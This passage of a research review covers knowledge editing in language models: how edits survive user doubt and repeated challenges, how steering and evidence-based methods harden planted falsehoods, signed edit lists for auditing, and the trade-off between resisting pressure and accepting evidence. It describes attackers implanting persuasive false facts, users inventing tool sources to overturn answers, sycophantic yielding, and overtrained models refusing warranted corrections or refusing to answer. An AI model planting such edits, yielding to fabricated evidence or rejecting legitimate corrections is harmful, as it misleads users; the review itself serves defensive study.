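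Both studies used the two scripted objections, on 150 and 120 CounterFact edits respectively. The table gives the share of replies with the new answer. ActAdd is a simpler method that adds one fixed vector to the model's state.

| Method and study | GPT-2 XL, doubt-only | GPT-2 XL, concession | Llama-2-7B, doubt-only | Llama-2-7B, concession |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ActAdd (Scialanga and colleagues) | 82% | 81% | 83% | 98% |
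| SAKE (Scialanga and colleagues) | 99% | 99% | 92% | 99% |
| SAKE (Cao, Wang and Schütze) | 99% | 99% | 92% | 96% |
| MEGA (Cao, Wang and Schütze) | 100% | 100% | 100% | 97% |

ROME scored between 1% and 41% on these prompts, so SAKE's improvement is large. A second laboratory found similar scores for SAKE, but ROME's were less stable. On Llama-2-7B with the concession message, ROME scored 23% in the first study and 41% in the second.

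As with SERAC, the original answer can return whenever the detector misses a question. On Llama-2-7B, SAKE gave the new answer to 82% of CounterFact's paraphrases, against 68% for ROME, but it left 86% of unrelated facts intact, against ROME's 93%. A looser threshold would catch more paraphrases but also disturb more unrelated facts. Steering suits a company that runs its own chatbot and wants to correct errors. It can't protect a deleted address in a published model, because anyone who downloads the weights can leave the steering out.

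### Whether two known prompts predict the rest

Another result in the MEGA study suggests that a model can pass the doubt test without retaining the edit. One variant steered only the attention output in the first 26 layers of GPT-2 XL. With this variant, the model gave the new answer to 16% of direct prompts but 100% of doubt-only prompts. The doubt-only prompts begin by stating the new answer, so the steering probably made the model more likely to repeat an answer already in the prompt. When a user asks a question and then objects, the new answer is in the conversation only if the model gave it first.

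The steering methods also did worse on famous subjects. On a set of edits about well-known people and things, GPT-2 XL gave the new answer to 45% of direct prompts with SAKE and Llama-2-7B to 47%. With MEGA, the figures were 80% and 82%. Both methods had reached 98% or 99% on CounterFact. The two sets may differ in more than popularity. ROME still succeeded on at least 96% of the edits about famous subjects. Neither study tested the doubt prompts on these edits.

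Cao, Yin and colleagues provide the clearest warning in a further test of their edits with invented evidence, where they extended the conversation by one turn. For each of 200 examples, they asked for the politician's position, challenged the answer, and then repeated the challenge in other words. The average scores again run from 0, when no reply states the new position, to 2.

| Edit with evidence | First answer | After one challenge | After a second challenge |
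|---|---|---|---|
| ROME, Llama-3.1-8B | 1.71 | 0.65 | 0.00 |
| Finetuning, Llama-3.1-8B | 1.92 | 0.31 | 0.00 |
| ROME, Mistral-7B | 1.84 | 1.09 | 0.57 |
| Finetuning, Mistral-7B | 1.92 | 1.01 | 0.51 |

In Llama, a second message with the same content removed every edit that had survived the first. Defences against other kinds of questioning have been similarly narrow. Training on paraphrases protected edits in GPT-J only against the exact paraphrases used.

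*Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* attributes the shortcuts behind many edits to the goal of editing, which is to change one output while changing the model as little as possible. Adversarial attacks work the same way. A fair test of a hardened edit would therefore use challenges its designers had not seen, preferably written by someone else.

### Hardening works for falsehoods too

A method that makes a correction resist pressure will usually do the same for a planted falsehood, because editing methods include no check on whether the new answer is true. The evidence for hardening comes largely from falsehoods. CounterFact edits install wrong answers, so the near-perfect scores for SAKE and MEGA measure how well steering preserves wrong answers under pressure. Cao, Yin and colleagues developed their evidence method specifically to show how an attacker could make a false claim persuasive.

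True answers might be easier to harden, since they fit the rest of what a model has learned. But the plausible falsehoods that Slocum and colleagues implanted also mostly held under pressure, and a correction may be implausible given what a model has learned if it has always had the fact wrong. *Benchmarking Safety Risks of Knowledge-Intensive Reasoning under Malicious Knowledge Editing* (2026) tested four open models and found that how well malicious edits survive repeated questioning also depends on the model and the editing method.

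Attackers can harden falsehoods even if publishers keep their corrections weak, so a better defence is to make legitimate edits easy to check. A publisher could release a list of every edit, with the old answer, the new answer and a source, and cryptographically sign it together with a fingerprint of the model's weights. Users could then confirm that the list came from the publisher and belongs to their copy of the model.

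An auditor needs the pre-edit weights to check that the list of edits is complete, because a signature doesn't prove this. MEMIT and AlphaEdit calculate their changes by formula and give identical results when rerun on the same edits in the same order (Anand, 2026, *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence*). An auditor could therefore apply the listed edits to the original model and compare the result with the published one. A difference too large to be a rounding error would mean that the publisher had also made unlisted changes.

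Keeping the pre-edit weights also makes mistaken edits reversible. Scialanga and colleagues cite earlier findings that editing a fact back to its original answer doesn't return the model to its previous state and can seriously harm its performance. With SAKE, each edit is a separate map, so a developer can remove one with little effect on the others.

These safeguards conflict with deletion. A public list can't include the address the publisher removed, and the pre-edit weights still contain it. The publisher could give only auditors access to those weights, but then the address would not be deleted everywhere.

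### Resisting insistence and accepting evidence

The other dilemma is that a model should keep a correct answer when a user merely insists, but change it when the user has good evidence. Updated facts go out of date too, so a model that keeps answering "Olivia Chow" whatever the evidence will be wrong after the next mayor takes office.

Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024), in *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*, show what happens when training rewards only resisting persuasion or only accepting it. They had two small models debate trivia questions, generated alternative replies at each turn, and scored each reply by the correct answers it contained and led to. They then trained models to prefer the better replies, using examples of resisting a wrong answer, examples of accepting a right one, or an equal mix of both. In the table, "keeps" is how often a model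 kept a correct answer when the other speaker proposed a wrong one, and "accepts" is how often it accepted a proposed correction.

| Training | Mistral-7B, keeps | Mistral-7B, accepts | Llama-3.1-70B, keeps | Llama-3.1-70B, accepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.3% | 65.6% | 54.5% | 61.5% |
| Resisting only | 64.7% | 22.4% | 50.7% | 13.7% |
| Accepting only | 20.9% | 62.6% | 41.7% | 66.2% |
| Both | 53.0% | 59.2% | 80.4% | 68.7% |

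Judging Mistral only by how often it kept its answer would favor the version that rejects most corrections. Counting only changes after "Are you sure?" could be even worse. The Llama model trained only to resist lost just 0.4 points of accuracy, but its starting accuracy was only 43.9%, partly because some training runs had produced models that refused to answer. With balanced training, Llama scored about 73% both before and after the challenge.

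Balanced training may not carry over to edited facts, though. A simple classifier could predict with 96% accuracy whether a balanced 8-billion-parameter Llama would switch answers, using only the probabilities the model gave to its own answer and to the proposed one. If the same pattern held for edited facts, whether the model kept an edited answer would depend on how probable the edit had made it, not on whether it was true.

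Later work finds that it is hard to train a model to resist pressure without also making it resist good evidence. Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, tested four small models with two kinds of follow-up message. One suggested a wrong answer and asked "Are you sure?", and the other supplied a reference note supporting the right answer. On a fact-checking dataset, training Llama-3.1-8B to resist pressure lowered the rate at which it abandoned correct answers by 32.9 points, but also lowered the rate at which it accepted good evidence by about 50 points. Training for both goals still failed to improve both on one to three of the four datasets, depending on the model.

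The trade-off did not appear on questions about little-known people and works, which resemble typical edited facts. After anti-pressure training, the same Llama's resistance to pressure on these questions rose by 41.9 points, and it also accepted more evidence. Ma, Zou and colleagues conclude that training should make models selective about changing their answers, not just less likely to change them.

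Current frontier models show the same pattern. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) found that Claude Opus 5 adopted a user's suggested answer 21% of the time, compared with 78% for Claude Sonnet 5. When the suggestion came from a source described as reliable, the rates rose to 27% and 98%, but Opus was also less likely than Sonnet to change its answer when the correction was warranted. Opus would look much better than Sonnet in a test that contained only unsupported objections.

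Models also have trouble telling real evidence from claimed evidence. In the same study, they were especially likely to adopt an answer returned by a lookup tool, but most were nearly as likely to adopt it when the user just said the tool had returned it. So a user who wants to undo a correction could invent a source.

Editing can make this judgement worse. Anand made 1,000 edits to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and tested it on unedited facts. For each question, the model received one correct, one outdated and one misleading document. Accuracy fell from 59.2% before the edits to 45.4% after MEMIT and 47.1% after a cautious form of LoRA. The LoRA model's score on MMLU, a standard exam for language models, didn't change, though the model became worse at predicting ordinary text. LoRA made the model rely more on its memory overall, while MEMIT made it rely more on documents, and both made it worse at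 identifying when each was right. A developer who adds thousands of corrections may therefore weaken the ability that lets users correct the model later.

Tests of hardened edits should score both behaviours on the same facts. Shapira and colleagues propose judging a changed answer by the support available when the model changed it, not by whether the new answer is true. The size of the change also matters. *BASIL* (2025) compares a model's shift in belief with the shift Bayes' rule gives, and finds that social pressure sometimes moves a model that updates too little closer to the right level of belief by accident. A test that records only whether the answer changed would count this as good reasoning.

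Hardened falsehoods would also be easier to correct if models accepted evidence. A user could overturn a planted vote result by showing the model a reliable record, even without knowing that the result was planted. Insistence alone would still not overturn a true result. Deleted personal details need a different standard, because no document from a stranger justifies disclosing someone's address. For those edits, the model should never give way.
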